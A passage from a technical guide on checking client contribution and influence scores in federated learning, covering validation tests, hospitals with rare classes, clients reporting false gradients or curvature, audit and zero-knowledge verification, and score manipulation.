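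Another known-answer test uses the classes each client holds. In *TraceFL*, Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) treat the clients that hold the predicted label as responsible for a prediction. In their example, ten hospitals train a model on images of colon tissue, and TraceFL traces a prediction of mucus to a hospital that has mucus images. It found a responsible client 99% of the time on average across 30 settings. However, this test assumes that holding a label is the same as having influence, so it cannot check a case where one hospital's mislabelled images of another tissue caused the prediction.

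### Removing the extremes and continuing training

The server can also start from the final model, drop the five highest-scored clients and train for another 20 rounds. It then repeats this from the same starting model without the five lowest-scored clients, without five random clients, and with all clients. The last two runs are controls, because extra training changes the loss even when no clients are removed. With three seeds, this takes 240 rounds instead of 151,500.

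If the scores are right, training without the top clients should give a higher loss than in the controls, and training without the bottom clients should give a lower one. Passing this test shows that the scores separate the extremes, which may be enough for deciding which clients to exclude. The test doesn't check the middle of the ranking or the score of any single client within the two groups.

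Continued training can also miss effects that the departed clients have already had on the model. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one local step per round, 20 rounds remove over 99.9% of the old effect along a direction with curvature 4, but only 18% along a direction with curvature 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in neural networks, influence estimates capture local changes around the trained model, while full retraining changes the model more broadly. Continued training stays close to the trained model, so using it as the reference makes the estimates look more accurate than full retraining would.

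### Comparing two unrelated estimators

Two estimators that work differently, such as distributed conjugate gradient and round-by-round Shapley values, should give similar rankings if both approximate the same effect. Comparing their rankings requires no retraining.

Disagreement between two scores is more informative than agreement. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared round-by-round Shapley values with a score based on the angle between a client's update and the combined update. The average rank correlations were between 0.00 and 0.21 on the four datasets, so the two scores could not both be good measures of contribution. Before drawing that conclusion, the server's operator should rerun each estimator with new seeds, because an estimator whose scores change from run to run will also disagree with any other estimator.

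Agreement between two methods shows that a ranking does not depend on one method's approximations, but the methods may share an error. If both use a validation set with no examples of a rare disease, both will undervalue the hospital that treats it. FedIF and TracIn would be a poor pair for this check because they use the same dot product.

### Clients with rare classes

A client with rare classes can look harmful in a vote. Suppose 4 of 99 testers have patients with a rare disease. Including a specialist hospital's data lowers the loss by 0.5 for each of these four and raises it by 0.01 for each of the other 95. The total loss falls by 1.05, so the hospital helps, but the testers vote 95 to 4 against it. This may be one reason why, on non-IID CIFAR-100, only 55% of the clients that lazy influence rejected were actually corrupted.

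Taking the median makes the problem worse. In *BlockFLow* (2020), each client tests every other client's model, and the median result becomes that model's score. To discourage false reports, the system also lowers the scores of testers whose results are far from the median. The specialist hospital could therefore be marked down both for its unusual model and for its honest but unusual test results.

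The typical sign is a low overall score but a large benefit for a few testers. Scoring each class or group of patients separately would reveal this, though the scores for small groups would be noisier.

### False gradients and curvature

The server has no access to the records, so it cannot recompute the gradients or Hessian-vector products that clients report. Tang and colleagues give this as a reason influence functions are unsuitable for direct use in federated learning.

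A client could use this to raise its own scores. Suppose only its records have any gradient or curvature along a certain direction. If the client reports a tenth of the true curvature and the server uses no damping, the solution s becomes ten times as large along that direction. The part of the client's scores that comes from that direction also grows tenfold, while other clients' scores stay the same.

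Some false replies are easy to detect. A Hessian is symmetric, so for any vectors u and v, uᵀ(Hv) must equal vᵀ(Hu). The product with u + v must also equal the sum of the two separate products. A server that sees individual replies can run both checks on each client, but with secure aggregation it can run them only on the total. The checks would catch random or careless replies, but not a client that multiplies its whole Hessian by ten or computes it from invented records.

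*Distributed Newton Can Communicate Less and Resist Byzantine Workers* (2020) presents a training method that tolerates some false gradients and Hessians. This protects the model but does not show whether a particular report is true.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, check gradients through random audits.

1. Each client publishes a cryptographic commitment to its data and later to each gradient. This fixes their content without revealing it.
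2. The system then chooses which gradients to audit.
3. A committee recomputes those gradients using multi-party computation, so no member sees the records.
4. The committee accepts a gradient if it differs from the recomputed one by no more than honest calculations normally do. A client that fails loses a deposit.

The table gives the estimated verification time for five clients over 1,000 rounds, with a model of 61,700 parameters and one record per gradient. The figures exclude communication time and come from different hardware. A zero-knowledge proof, the first method listed, shows that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs.

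| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs, faster of two versions | 3.4 hours |
| Multi-party computation for every gradient | 32 minutes |
| Random audits of 1% | 19 seconds |

In tests on three models, no attack succeeded and the check rejected no honest gradient, but the tests assumed that every attacked step was audited. If only 1% of rounds are audited, a client that cheats in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of being caught. A client that cheats once has a 1% chance, so a single false reply to an influence query would usually go undetected. The method covers only gradients. A similar audit could probably cover Hessian-vector products, but Su and colleagues did not test this. Since the committee checks only that a gradient follows from the committed data, a client with bad or invented records would also pass.

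The server may be dishonest too. *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator that secretly moves 5% of a $1 million payout from a small rural hospital to a large one. Its system produces a zero-knowledge proof that the scores follow from the committed data. This takes seconds to minutes, and anyone can check the proof in under five seconds. However, the operator must hold all the data, which rules out a normal federation, and the scores are Shapley values for a method similar to nearest neighbours. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the test results that federated clients report, which is closer to what voting schemes need.

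A scoring rule can also remove the direct reward for lying. In the Everybody-Else score that Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose, each client reports how much the others together improved the model, and a client's score depends only on the other clients' reports. The score works with secure aggregation, but a client can still lower its rivals' scores. With six clients, one client's reports accounted for 13% to 31% of another's score. The rule also rewards clients that add nothing. In a three-client example, one such client receives a quarter of the total.

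### Gaming the scores

Clients can also manipulate their scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single participant can substantially raise its measured contribution while the model's accuracy holds, so stable accuracy is no evidence that the scores haven't been manipulated. A better warning sign is a client with a high or rising score when the model does about as well without it. A federation that pays by score could check for this by removing a few of its best-paid clients from a copy of the model and continuing training, though removing an honest client may also have little effect if other clients have similar data.
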